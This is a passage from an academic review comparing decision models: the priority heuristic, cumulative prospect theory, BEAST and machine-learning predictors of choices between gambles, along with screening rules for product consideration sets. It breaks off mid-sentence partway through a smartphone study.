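|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4,000 at .50, otherwise 1,300 | 3,900 at .35, otherwise 1,000 |
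| Second pair | 3,150 at .50, otherwise 950 | 4,000 at .40, otherwise 1,200 |

In both pairs, the minimum gains are too close to decide the choice, so someone who uses the priority heuristic moves on to the probabilities, stops there and chooses the gamble on the left. That gamble has a higher minimum, maximum and expected value than the other in the first pair, but is worse on all three in the second.

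Hilbig gave 41 people 36 pairs of randomly generated gambles, leaving out pairs in which one gamble dominated the other or the ratio of their expected values was above two. The pairs were divided equally among those in which none, one, two or all three of the other reasons agreed with the heuristic.

| Other reasons that agree | Choices the heuristic predicted | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|
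| None | 19% | 9.1 seconds |
| One | 39% | 9.9 seconds |
| Two | 96% | 8.1 seconds |
| Three | 96% | 7.7 seconds |

The heuristic predicted 63% of all the choices, but when Hilbig split them up, he found that it did much worse than a coin toss when most of the other reasons favored the option it did not predict.

Hilbig tested the defence that people use a single reason but differ in which one they check first, giving each participant whichever of the six possible orders fitted best. The original order was best for only one person, while a rule that starts with the probabilities best described 19 people. Even with these personal orders, the share of correct predictions rose from 27% when no other reason agreed to 96% when all three did.

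People might also use a different reason on each trial. Someone who picked one of the four reasons at random would agree with the priority heuristic 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on whether one, two, three or all four reasons favored its choice. The jump from 39% to 96% is too steep to fit that pattern. It seems more likely that people counted the reasons on each side, which would also explain why they took longest when the reasons were split two against two. Counting is itself a heuristic, close to tallying, so Hilbig's data are much stronger evidence against one-reason decision making than against simple rules in general.

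Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the steps of the heuristic directly. Fifty participants chose between imaginary bets on horses. The difference between the minimum gains was either a seventh of the maximum gain, which is enough to end the search under the heuristic, or a fourteenth, which is not. Fiedler also varied the general chance of winning and the difference between the probabilities.

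Participants chose between a bet that paid 126 with a probability of .54 and otherwise 82, and a bet that paid 103 with a probability of .14 and otherwise 100. The expected values are 106 and 100, so this is a hard choice. The minimum payoffs differ by 18, which exceeds the heuristic's threshold of 10, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the second bet, which has the higher minimum. However, 76% of participants chose the first.

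When the difference was a seventh, the heuristic always predicted the safer bet, yet people took the riskier one 73% of the time. A large difference in probabilities raised this share from 61% to 88%, although someone using the heuristic would never have looked at the probabilities. Overall, the heuristic predicted 52.6% of individual choices. Restricting the analysis to bets with expected values within 20% of each other, as its developers had suggested in 2008, gave 52.9%. Participants agreed with one another well enough that careless answers cannot explain the poor score.

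Hilbig cites further evidence from Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch, whose 2008 experiment tested the priority heuristic against CPT. When the two models predicted different choices and researchers could fit CPT's parameters, people mostly chose as CPT predicted.

### How would anyone know that a choice is hard?

Critics also objected to the heuristic's restricted domain. Hilbig reports a simulation by Birnbaum in which fewer than half of randomly generated pairs of gambles met the conditions for using the heuristic. In another critique from 2008, Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang questioned the exclusion of dominance, where one gamble is better in every way, since any sensible rule should handle such a choice.

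The reply was that people first check quickly for an obvious winner. They choose a gamble if it has a large advantage and the other has none, and otherwise they use the priority heuristic. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer compare this check to seeing that 71 × 11 is larger than 18 × 13 without multiplying.

Fiedler still objected that someone who can roughly compare expected values to choose a rule could use the same comparison to choose a gamble. He also argued that if researchers test the heuristic only on gambles with similar expected values, a low probability always comes with a high prize. They therefore never see whether a very good prize can outweigh a poor minimum, which is where the heuristic's predictions differ from those of its rivals.

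The first objection is less serious than the second. A rough comparison may settle a choice between 65 and 16 but be useless between 31 and 30, so people would still need another rule for close cases. But the initial check adds a part to the model, and the heuristic still fails on some of Birnbaum's pairs where the check finds no obvious winner.

### Watching people search

To test the heuristic's steps as well as its choices, Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students as they chose between gambles. For two-outcome gambles, the median decision time was 9.3 seconds when the heuristic stops after one reason and 10.1 seconds when it uses three. For five-outcome gambles, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds.

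In 2008, Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes people opened. Of their 28 tests of the priority heuristic, 11 were in the predicted direction, 3 were in the opposite direction and 14 were not significant. They concluded that the heuristic misses major features of how people acquire information.

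The heuristic's inventors answered that critics should compare its errors with those of a rival. In their 2008 reply, they assumed that people first read everything once, one gamble at a time, and only then start comparing. Much of the movement between boxes should then stay within a gamble even if people use the priority heuristic. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013), Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, including all three inventors, derived quantitative predictions from both the priority heuristic and cumulative prospect theory.

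In their first experiment, 40 students made 24 choices between gambles with similar expected values. The table shows how often the students made each of three kinds of move between boxes. The ranges cover problems in which the heuristic stops after one, two or three reasons.

| Move | Priority heuristic | Weighing and adding | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an outcome to its probability | 42–50% | 57% | 35–38% |
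| Another move within the same gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 17–19% |
| To the same reason in the other gamble | 25–33% | 14% | 23–26% |

The heuristic came slightly closer in every comparison, with an average error of 5.4 percentage points, against 6.2 for weighing and adding and 6.8 for opening boxes at random. But it was less accurate in predicting how often people opened each box, with an error of 12.5, against 9.8 for weighing and adding. People also opened slightly fewer boxes when the heuristic called for more reasons, averaging 13.2 for one reason and 11.9 for three.

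Pachur and colleagues found that people often returned to an outcome on which the gambles differed a lot. Two similar numbers may be easier to remember as one, so people have less need to look at them again. If so, the number of looks does not measure how much a reason matters for the choice, which weakens the evidence on both sides.

In this experiment, the priority heuristic correctly predicted 62.6% of individual choices, and CPT with the 1992 median parameters predicted 58.9%. No model could have scored very high, because people's answers to repeated problems correlated at only .26.

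A second experiment had 48 problems on which the heuristic and CPT predicted opposite choices. In the hard problems, where the two gambles had nearly equal expected values, the heuristic predicted 62% of choices and CPT 38%. When one expected value was five or six times the other, the heuristic predicted 25% and CPT 75%. People also moved between the gambles more in the hard problems, as expected if they switch from weighing each gamble's outcomes to comparing the gambles.

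This result supports the heuristic's restricted domain, but the comparison again depended on parameters taken from other studies. Pachur and colleagues chose problems on which the heuristic disagreed with CPT under both the 1992 medians and Lopes and Oden's values. They did not require disagreement under Erev's parameters, with which CPT often predicts the same choice as the heuristic. Given a .60 chance of 50 or a .30 chance of 100, for example, the priority heuristic predicts the choice of 50 because it is more likely. CPT predicts 100 with the 1992 medians, but 50 with Erev's exponent of .33 and γ of .75. All the minimum gains in the second experiment were zero, so the heuristic's success on the hard problems came entirely from its second step, which in these problems favors the likelier prize. CPT with more risk aversion can also predict that preference.

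### Fitting CPT to a heuristic's choices

The overlap between the models suggests that CPT could also be used to study heuristics. In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) simulated choices between gambles using five heuristics. They then fitted CPT to these choices, as if people had made them, to see whether its parameters would show how each heuristic treats the information.

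Two of the heuristics, minimax and maximax, ignore probabilities. A person using minimax takes the gamble with the better worst outcome, and a person using maximax takes the one with the better best outcome. Fitting CPT to either heuristic gave a very low γ, which means a strongly curved weighting function and little sensitivity to probabilities. Two heuristics that always use probabilities gave a γ close to 1. The priority heuristic, which uses probabilities only sometimes, fell in between.

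Pachur and colleagues then varied how often the priority heuristic reached its second step, using three sets of problems in which probabilities decided 25%, 50% or 75% of the choices. The fitted γ rose from one set to the next, although the simulated decision maker followed the same rule throughout. A change in γ between two experiments may therefore come from the problems rather than the people, which could partly explain why borrowed parameters predicted choices so poorly in the 2006 contests.

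When CPT was fitted to each heuristic's choices on two-outcome gambles, it reproduced 96% of maximax's choices but only 69% of the priority heuristic's. One set of weights cannot fully reproduce the choices of a rule that relies on different reasons in different problems.

Because of this gap, researchers can tell the models apart if people are reasonably consistent. Pachur and colleagues generated choices from CPT and from each heuristic, reversed some of them at random, and tried to identify which model had produced them. They succeeded every time, even when a third of the choices were reversed. When 40% were reversed, they still identified the priority heuristic 94% of the time but CPT only 28%. They mistook almost half of the simulated CPT users for guessers and another 12% for users of the priority heuristic. In very noisy data, this method can make heuristics look more common than they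 are.

The team also tested the idea on 80 people, who each made 44 choices between possible losses of money and 44 between medicines with possible side effects. The team matched each side effect with the sum the person would have paid to avoid it. CPT gave a γ of .44 for the money and .32 for the medicines, along with other changes that resembled the minimax profile. When the researchers classified people directly, expected value best described 91% of them for money but only 51% for medicines, while the share of minimax users rose from 5% to 36%. For the minimax users, the lower γ probably means that they skipped the probabilities altogether rather than weighing distorted ones.

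## Prediction tournaments for choices between gambles

The 2006 contests compared the priority heuristic with a few rivals on four sets of problems. Later comparisons covered many more models and problems, but the best-performing model varied. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021), in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, tested 58 models on 19 data sets, and versions of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) ranked at or near the top. In open competitions in 2015 and 2018, variants of a different model, BEAST, predicted best. In BEAST, people imagine a few possible outcomes of each gamble.

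### Fifty-eight models, one person at a time

He and colleagues collected 19 data sets containing 76,910 choices by 825 people. Each choice was between two gambles with at most two outcomes each. In twelve of the data sets the gambles involved only gains, and in the other seven they involved both gains and losses.

They fitted every model to each person separately and cross-validated it, holding out a tenth of that person's choices at a time. Each person had made 50 to 150 choices, so they had 45 to 135 choices per person for estimating a model's parameters.

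The predictions were scored in three ways. Prediction error is the share of choices for which the model favoured the wrong option. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the choice, which counts as 0 or 1. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. If a model gives option A a probability of .60 and the person chooses option B, the Brier score for that choice is .36 and the log-loss is .92. If the model had given A a probability of .90, the scores would be .81 and 2.30. The choice adds the same amount to prediction error in both cases.

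For gains, the lowest prediction error, about 16%, came from a dual-systems model, in which both deliberation and emotion influence choice. On log-loss, the best model was CPT with Drazen Prelec's probability weighting function. For mixed gambles, two versions of CPT had the lowest prediction error, about 29%. The choice of score affected the full rankings less than it affected which model came first, with rank correlations across scores above .94 for gains and above .75 for mixed gambles.

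Pure heuristics did badly. Jonathan Leland's similarity model, in which people disregard differences that seem small, ranked above the priority heuristic and all the others. It was also the only heuristic that turned payoffs into subjective values. Models with subjective values had an average prediction error of 17% for gains and 32% for mixed gambles, compared with 34% and 38% for models without them, which included expected value as well as the other heuristics.

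A heuristic predicts a single option, so He and colleagues assumed that people depart from its prediction at a constant rate. For models that compute a value for each gamble, they used a more flexible error rule, under which people make fewer mistakes when the values are further apart. This flexibility can help those models on the Brier score and log-loss. It cannot explain the heuristics' poor results on prediction error, because a constant error rate below one half never changes which option a model predicts is more likely to be chosen.

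Some heuristics, including a rule that treats all outcomes as equally likely, predicted choices reasonably well in one 2018 experiment. He et al. point out that some of the experiment's problems asked people to accept or reject an even chance of winning or losing, and for those problems the rule's assumption is correct.

No single model was best for everyone, but He and colleagues found that using whichever model best fitted each person's training choices predicted less well than using one good model for all. With 58 candidates and so few choices, the best-fitting model is often best by chance, and a long list of rules creates the same danger for the adaptive toolbox. Averaging the models worked better. On log-loss, one weighted average beat the best single model for 72% of people choosing between gambles with gains and 88% of those choosing between mixed gambles.

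### How BEAST works

He and colleagues left out models that need simulations to make predictions, and so excluded BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, developed it for described gambles, gambles with unknown probabilities and repeated choices with feedback. In its simplest form, a person chooses A over B if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

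EV is the expected value, ST is the average outcome in a small mental sample, and e is a random error with a mean of zero. The error is zero if one option dominates the other.

For each draw, the person uses one of four sampling tools on both options. The table shows the result of each tool for a choice between a .80 chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000.

| Tool | What the person imagines | What one draw favours |
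|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | An outcome drawn with the stated probabilities | The gamble 80% of the time, the sure sum 20% |
| Uniform | An outcome drawn as if all were equally likely | Each option half the time |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst outcome | The sure sum |
| Sign | Only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or zero | Neither option 80% of the time, the sure sum 20% |

Contingent pessimism applies only under certain conditions on the ratio of the two worst outcomes, which Erev and colleagues adapted from the priority heuristic.

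Suppose someone makes five draws. In three, the gamble pays 4,000, which is 1,000 more than the sure sum. In the other two, the person imagines the worst outcome, which is 3,000 less than the sure sum. The average difference is (3 × 1,000 − 2 × 3,000)/5 = −600. Adding the gamble's advantage of 200 in expected value gives −400, so the person takes the sure 3,000 unless the random error reverses the choice. If the choice is between a .20 chance of 4,000 and a .25 chance of 3,000, both worst outcomes are 0 and pessimism no longer favours the smaller prize. BEAST can therefore produce the reversal that refuted expected utility theory without transforming payoffs or probabilities.

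The draws for the two options are correlated, so a lucky draw for one tends to go with a lucky draw for the other. Each draw compares the gambles in a single imagined situation, and a large gap between their outcomes represents the regret the person would feel after choosing wrongly. Another draw may leave that situation out, whereas in most earlier regret models every possible situation influences every choice.

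The probability of using the unbiased tool is 1/(β + 1), and the three biased tools share the rest equally. With β = 3, each tool has a chance of one in four. In the model, people differ in β, the number of draws they make, the size of their errors and the threshold for pessimism. Its four free parameters set the upper limits of the ranges for these values.

BEAST is not a fast-and-frugal heuristic because, although its sampling part may skip outcomes, its expected values use all the information. It is also an as-if model. Its developers think that people recognize a situation as similar to earlier ones and do what worked then, and the model uses small samples to approximate the result.

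### The competitions of 2015 and 2018

Teams in the 2015 competition submitted three versions of CPT, and the best had 1.87 times BEAST's error. *DC44*, Cohen and Cohen's entry to the same competition, modified BEAST and reached a mean squared error of .0088 on the competition problems. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) gave a standard learning algorithm features based on the psychology behind BEAST, and the algorithm outperformed all the other learning-based entries.

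*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second competition. The organizers published people's choices in 210 problems and asked teams to predict the share of people choosing each option in 60 new ones. Participants chose 25 times in each problem and received feedback after every choice from the sixth onwards. Teams had to submit a working program before the organizers released the new problems, so nobody could adjust a model to those problems.

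The organizers converted each model's error into an "equivalent number of observations". A model with a score of 10 predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of ten people who have already faced the problem.

| Entry in 2018 | Rank among 20 | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with BEAST's forecasts and components | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry without machine learning, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
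| Only entry without behavioral theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The top two entries are too close to separate, and 14 entries in all were not significantly worse than the winner. The entry without theory was significantly worse.

Nobody entered CPT in 2018, so Plonsky and colleagues tested older models themselves. They used only choices between gambles with known probabilities that people made before getting any feedback, which is where CPT should do best. They fitted the older models to 182 problems and tested them on 48. They also gave each model's forecast and the problem's features to a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees.

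| Model | Error alone | Equivalent observations | Error with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | .0100 | 15.24 | .0092 |
| CPT with an error term | .0198 | 7.24 | .0190 |
| Decision by sampling | .0434 | 3.20 | .0311 |
| CPT without an error term | .1406 | .97 | .0232 |
| Priority heuristic | .2378 | .57 | .0375 |

According to decision by sampling, people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have in mind. The priority heuristic scored .57, which means that it predicted the next person's choice less well than one other person's choice would have.

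This test was also hard for the heuristic's rivals, but it was not neutral. Some of the organizers had developed BEAST for the 2015 competition, which supplied 150 of the training problems. BEAST was also trained on choices with feedback and on problems with unknown probabilities, and the other models were not. However, Plonsky and colleagues expected choices without feedback to put BEAST at a disadvantage, since its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback. Because the test was blind, no model could be tuned to the new problems, but those problems came from the space of gambles for which BEAST was designed.

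### The comparison with BEAST put back in

In *Beyond analytic bounds*, Agassi and Plonsky (2024) tried to explain why CPT won one comparison and BEAST the other. They repeated the analysis by He and colleagues with BEAST included and found errors in the data. In three data sets from one experiment, the task labels did not match the choices. In a fourth, people had faced many of the tasks twice, so some tasks appeared in both the training and the test choices. They dropped all four, leaving 15 data sets with 1,565 tasks. The mislabelled data came from the same 2018 paper as the experiment in which heuristics had done well. If they came from that same experiment, the heuristics' success may be partly an artefact of the mislabelling.

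The original BEAST predicted choices between mixed gambles fairly well and choices between gambles over gains poorly. It always gives the difference in expected value as much weight as the mental sample, which is too much for people who often pass up the higher expected value. Agassi and Plonsky therefore also tested a more adaptable version, AdaBEAST. It has a separate probability for each sampling tool and no expected-value term, though the estimate of a person who draws a large unbiased sample will still be close to the expected value.

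Among all the models, AdaBEAST ranked fifth for mixed gambles and tenth for gains. CPT with Prelec's weighting function predicted mixed gambles significantly better, with an average squared error .0054 lower. For gains, the difference was .0029, which could be due to chance.

The models' ranking depended on the tasks. Much of the original BEAST's poor performance came from experiments in which the researchers had designed the gambles to show how one task influences another. AdaBEAST beat all 58 models in the only two data sets made up entirely of randomly drawn tasks. This is limited evidence, because the two sets cover only 90 people and one came from the paper that introduced BEAST.

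The ranking also changed when Agassi and Plonsky predicted the choices of people whose data they had not used to fit the models. For each person, they averaged a model's predictions for everyone else who faced the same task. For mixed gambles, both versions of BEAST were now among the top three, and neither differed significantly from CPT. For gains, the most accurate model was salience theory, in which people give more weight to outcomes that stand out, but AdaBEAST was not significantly worse.

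He and colleagues had concluded that subjective values and distorted probabilities are key to good predictions, since all the leading models used both. AdaBEAST predicts well without either, although its developers knew of the earlier results when they relaxed BEAST's assumptions, and it never finished first overall.

### How the rules of a contest change the winner

To compare a heuristic with an optimization model, a researcher has to decide how to convert the heuristic's prediction that everyone will choose A into a forecast of the percentage who will. Suppose that in each of ten problems, 70% of people choose one option and 30% the other. A heuristic correctly predicts the majority option in nine problems. A weighting model forecasts that 60% will choose the majority option in eight problems and 40% in the other two, so it gets the majority wrong in those two.

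| Score | Heuristic | Weighting model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices predicted | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Squared error, heuristic without slips | .130 | .026 |
| Squared error, heuristic with 10% slips | .072 | .026 |
| Squared error, heuristic with 34% slips | .014 | .026 |

The heuristic predicts majority choices better than the weighting model does. Its squared error is much larger than the weighting model's without a slip rate (the probability that a person chooses against the heuristic's prediction), but smaller with a suitable one. A fair comparison would estimate the slip rate from other problems, just as it would estimate the weighting model's parameters.

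Plonsky and colleagues' results for CPT show the same effect in real data, where adding an error term cut the squared error from .1406 to .0198. The priority heuristic evidently had no such term, and its error was .2378. The published scores imply that forecasting an even split in every problem would have produced an error of at most .12, about half as large. A fitted slip rate would have brought the heuristic at least close to that level, because a rule with a 50% slip rate forecasts an even split.

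But the missing error term probably does not account for the whole gap. A random forest can learn that when a model predicts everyone will take A, perhaps 70% do. With that correction, the error was .0375 for the heuristic and .0232 for CPT without an error term, so CPT's predictions were still more informative. A defender of the heuristic could object that its inventors recommend it only for gambles with similar expected values, and the 48 problems were not limited to those.

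The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking by itself. In the 2013 experiment by Pachur and colleagues, the priority heuristic beat CPT by 62% to 38% on problems with nearly equal expected values and lost by 25% to 75% on problems where they were far apart. If a share h of a test consists of the first kind, the heuristic wins when

.62h + .25(1 − h) > .38h + .75(1 − h)

which is true if h is above about .68. With three quarters hard problems the heuristic would win by 53% to 47%, and with half it would lose by 44% to 57%. Neither mix is the correct one unless the researcher says which choices the model is meant to predict.

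The best model also depends on whether the people whose behavior is being predicted have been observed before. Agassi and Plonsky suggest that a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient will keep taking a medicine needs a model fitted to that patient, while a government planning a tax on sugary drinks needs to predict people it has never observed. A flexible model has the advantage for the doctor if there is enough data on the patient, but its sensitivity to individual quirks is of little use to the government.

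Researchers also need to give each model comparable data. In the 2006 contests, CPT used parameters from other experiments, whereas He and colleagues gave it dozens of choices by the person it had to predict. CPT could therefore fail in the contests and succeed in their study without contradiction.

### How much is left to predict?

Even a perfect model cannot predict every choice if people are inconsistent. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, measured how consistently people chose when they faced the same gambles again. For described gambles, the predictions of current models matched people's choices more closely than people's repeated choices matched each other.

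This is not necessarily a sign of overfitting. Someone who chooses A 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat an earlier choice only 58% of the time (.70² + .30²), while a model that always predicts A will be right 70% of the time. Sifar and Srivastava's other finding, that models of described gambles predicted the same people's choices poorly in another session, is more damaging because it means the models had probably captured something about the session as well as the person.

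Economists compare a model with both a naive forecast and the best achievable one. A measure they call completeness is

(E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*)

where E₀ is the error of the naive forecast, E the model's error and E* the lowest error anyone could achieve with the same information. Researchers usually estimate E* with a flexible learning algorithm. If an even-split forecast had an error of .10 on the 48 problems from 2018, and .0092 were the lowest possible, CPT with an error term would be 88% complete and decision by sampling 62%. These percentages would fall if someone found a better algorithm.

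A model can be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it can describe almost anything. To distinguish these cases, the economists Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a measure of restrictiveness, which depends on how badly a theory fits artificial data. They concluded that CPT, given enough data, would predict almost any behavior as long as people avoid dominated gambles. Agassi and Plonsky use this to explain CPT's success with familiar individuals. By the same standard, the priority heuristic is very restrictive, since it allows only one pattern of choices. Its successes and failures are therefore more informative than CPT's.

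### Learning algorithms with and without theory

The 2018 winner combined a theory, BEAST, with a learning algorithm. The algorithm used the features of each problem, along with 13 hand-built features based on BEAST's mechanisms and BEAST's forecast. Predictions got worse when Plonsky and colleagues removed either the forecast or the hand-built features. The winner's forecasts correlated at .963 with BEAST's, so the algorithm mostly made small corrections to BEAST's forecasts.

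Plonsky reports in a later workshop paper of the same title that the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, outperformed deep learning models on large data sets. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), finds that theory can improve predictions in data-rich settings even where the theory predicts badly by itself.

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues applied machine learning to data from a very large experiment to search for new theories of risky choice. Agassi and Plonsky cite this work as evidence that good predictions need to account for context, meaning that the appeal of one gamble depends on the other. Expected utility and CPT rule out this dependence, whereas BEAST and the priority heuristic allow it. The heuristics' advocates may therefore be right that people compare gambles directly, even if they are wrong about the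 steps people follow.

Centaur, the language model that stood in for human participants in AutoCog's longer search, needed far more data. Its developers trained it on more than ten million decisions, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* (2025). *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and that it generalized to new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains. This weakens the argument that only a compact theory can generalize. Theories may still be useful as inputs, since Centaur was compared only with theories on their own.

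### When the data are few or the setting changes

Transfer tests measure how well a model fitted in one setting predicts in another. In an early example from 2006, CPT performed weakly with borrowed parameters. Agassi and Plonsky tested models on new people and new tasks within the same experiment, and they recommend testing on entirely new experiments as well. According to the 2025 article, BEAST-GB has since predicted behavior in unfamiliar experiments better than a direct generalization from observed choices did.

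A model that describes choices well in one setting may do poorly in another. In *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences?*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2019) used six data sets to estimate whether each person was best described by CPT, expected utility or a model in which people respond to a gamble's average, variance and skewness (how lopsided its outcomes are). For gambles with two or three outcomes, CPT best described everyone who had read the probabilities, while the skewness model best described everyone who had learned about the gambles by drawing sample outcomes. With simpler gambles, both groups included some people best described by CPT and others best described by the skewness model.

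A theory is most useful when there are too few choices for an algorithm to learn from. The 2018 tournament had 210 training problems, and all but one of the 20 teams used behavioral theory. A theory can also generate training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried to predict choices between gambles described in words instead of numbers. It used BEAST to generate 20,000 artificial choices between numerical gambles and trained some of its models on these before moving on to the verbal ones.

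A simple heuristic could serve the same purpose, but only if its choices resemble people's closely enough. On the 2018 problems, the random forest predicted worse with the priority heuristic's forecasts than with any other model's.

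## Which products shoppers consider: screening rules against additive utility

In most of the gambling experiments, people compared two options at a time. Someone shopping for a phone or a car may face dozens. Many marketing researchers think that shoppers with so many options first cut them down to a consideration set, the few they will evaluate seriously, and then compare those more carefully. Hauser (2017), in *Consideration-set heuristics*, argues that this two-stage process is rational when there are many products or features, and that it is also rational to use heuristics for the screening.

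Conjoint analysis, the standard optimization model in market research, usually has no screening stage. People rate, rank or choose between product descriptions. The researcher then estimates a weight for each feature and predicts new preferences with the weighted additive rule. Most users of conjoint analysis treat it as an as-if model.

### Five rules and four devices

Suppose a shop sells four satellite navigation (GPS) devices:

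| Device | Under 200 | Long battery life | Large screen | Traffic alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no | yes |

Under a conjunctive rule, the shopper considers a device only if it has every required feature. Under a disjunctive rule, one of the listed features is enough. A disjunction of conjunctions lists several bundles of features, and a device needs at least one complete bundle.

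| Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | under 200 and long battery life | considers A |
| Disjunctive | under 200 or large screen | considers A, B and C |
| Disjunction of conjunctions | (under 200 and long battery life) or (large screen and traffic alerts) | considers A and B |
| Lexicographic | price first, then screen, battery, alerts | ranks them C, A, B, D |
| Elimination by aspects | drop devices that cost 200 or more, then those with short battery life | only A is left |

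The disjunction of conjunctions could describe a shopper who wants either a cheap, long-lasting device for hiking or a large one with traffic alerts for the car. C and D both have only half of each bundle, so they suit neither purpose.

When Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972, he made the order of elimination random, with important features more likely to come up early. Suppose the weights are .4 for price, .3 for battery, .2 for screen and .1 for alerts. The shopper chooses A if price comes first and battery then comes up before screen (.4 × .6), or if battery comes first and price then comes up before alerts (.3 × .8), for a total probability of 48%. Later researchers mostly use a version with a fixed order, as in the table.

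### What additive weights can copy

An additive model can reproduce any lexicographic order if its weights fall steeply enough. Give the nth feature in the order a weight of 2^(1−n), so that price counts 1, screen 1/2, battery 1/4 and alerts 1/8. The devices then score 1.5 for C, 1.25 for A, .625 for B and .375 for D, which is the lexicographic ranking. With N features, the weights after the nth add up to

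2^(1−n) − 2^(1−N)

This is always slightly less than the nth weight, so the weights are noncompensatory, like those that made a linear rule agree with take-the-best.

Even weights that decrease gradually, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, give the same ranking of these four devices, so the ranking alone would not show whether a shopper makes trade-offs.

No additive model with a cutoff, however, can reproduce the hiker-and-driver rule, under which shoppers consider A and B but reject C and D. To match that rule, A and B must each score at least some cutoff t, and C and D must each score less. Then A and B together score at least 2t, and C and D together score less than 2t. But each pair contains every feature exactly once, so the two sums must be equal whatever the weights.

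### The GPS study

In *Disjunctions of conjunctions, cognitive simplicity, and consideration sets* (2010), John Hauser, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested rules of this kind on shoppers' judgments of GPS devices. They estimated each person's rule from the devices that person said they would consider, then used it to predict which devices they would consider in a delayed validation task.

Hauser and colleagues used two machine-learning methods to find disjunctions of conjunctions and compared them with ten rivals. The rivals were five kinds of model, from conjunctive and disjunctive rules to additive utility, each estimated both by machine learning and by a Bayesian method. The disjunctions of conjunctions predicted best, both on the share of devices classified correctly and on a measure of how much information the predictions carried. The result held when they changed the sample, how they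 presented the devices and how they asked about consideration.

The second measure matters because people reject most products. In a smartphone study described below, people who picked a consideration set included, on average, between six and seven of the 32 phones. A forecast that nobody would consider any phone would therefore be right about 80% of the time, but it would carry no information because it treats every phone the same.

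Such rules are hard to estimate because there are so many of them. With 16 yes-or-no features, a conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each one, which gives 3^16, or about 43 million, possible conjunctions. A disjunction can combine any number of these. It can even overfit completely by giving every product the person considered its own conjunction.

Limiting complexity removes most of these possibilities. Only 512 conjunctions use one or two of the 16 features, and 34,112 use up to four. A set of 32 products has about 4.3 billion possible consideration sets, so a single rule with at most two features can match very few of them by chance. Hauser and colleagues therefore searched for "cognitively simple" rules with few, short bundles. This restriction does little harm if shoppers screen on a few features, and it greatly reduces variance.

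A single conjunction is a disjunction of conjunctions with one bundle. The method's success therefore does not show that many people use rules with two or more bundles, the kind that additive utility cannot reproduce.

### Inferring a screen from the final choice

Often a researcher knows only what someone bought. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, infer the screen from such final choices. A product that fails the screen has no chance of being chosen, and the person compares the rest by their utility. In logit form, a common way of turning utilities into choice probabilities, the chance of choosing product j is

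P(j) = Iⱼ exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ Iₖ exp(Vₖ)

where V is the product's weighted total and I is 1 if it passes the screen and 0 if it fails.

Suppose someone chooses five times from four equally attractive devices, two of which cost less than 200, and always takes one of the cheaper two. If the shopper considers all four devices, each choice has a probability of 1/4. If the shopper first screens out any device that doesn't cost less than 200, each choice has a probability of 1/2, so the five choices together are 32 times as probable. A single purchase above 200 would refute this screening rule.

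An additive model with a huge weight on price also gives each choice a probability of nearly 1/2. The two explanations predict different choices only when the shop offers an expensive device that is excellent in every other way. The screening rule still excludes it, while the additive shopper may buy it if its other advantages are large enough.

Few people make enough choices in one study to show which rule a person uses from that person's choices alone. Gilbride and Allenby used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's cutoffs and weights as draws from a population distribution, so that data on other people help to estimate them. Applied to choices between cameras, the model classified 58% of people as screening on one feature, 33% on two and 2% on three, with 8% not screening. Conjunctive screening fitted these choices better than disjunctive screening.

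A second paper, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (2006), compared elimination by aspects with an economic model of why people screen on some features and not others. On data from a commercial conjoint study, the economic model did better than elimination by aspects and about as well as conjunctive screening. Other researchers later let the screening rules include maximum values as well as minimum ones, and found that people apply maximums mainly to prices. On three sets of choices, screening with or without maximums predicted better than additive utility alone.

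### Smartphones in two seconds

In *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (2007), Yee, Dahan and colleagues estimated lexicographic rules directly. They showed 339 students 32 smartphones that differed on seven features, including price, brand and carrier. About half of the students ranked all 32 phones. The others picked the phones they would consider and ranked only those. After a short intelligence test, meant to clear their memory of the first task, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones, which served as the holdout.

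Yee and colleagues broke the seven features into 16 aspects, such as "flip phone" or "costs $499". In their most general rule, a person goes through the aspects in a personal order and uses each one to accept or eliminate phones. Sixteen aspects have about 21 trillion possible orders, before counting the choice between accepting and eliminating. Checking every order for one student would have taken about 14 years on the researchers' laptop.

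Their shortcut relies on the fact that an aspect can only decide between phones that all earlier aspects left tied. Which phones those are depends on which aspects came earlier, but not on their order. The lowest possible number of mistakes for a set S of aspects can therefore be built up from smaller sets:

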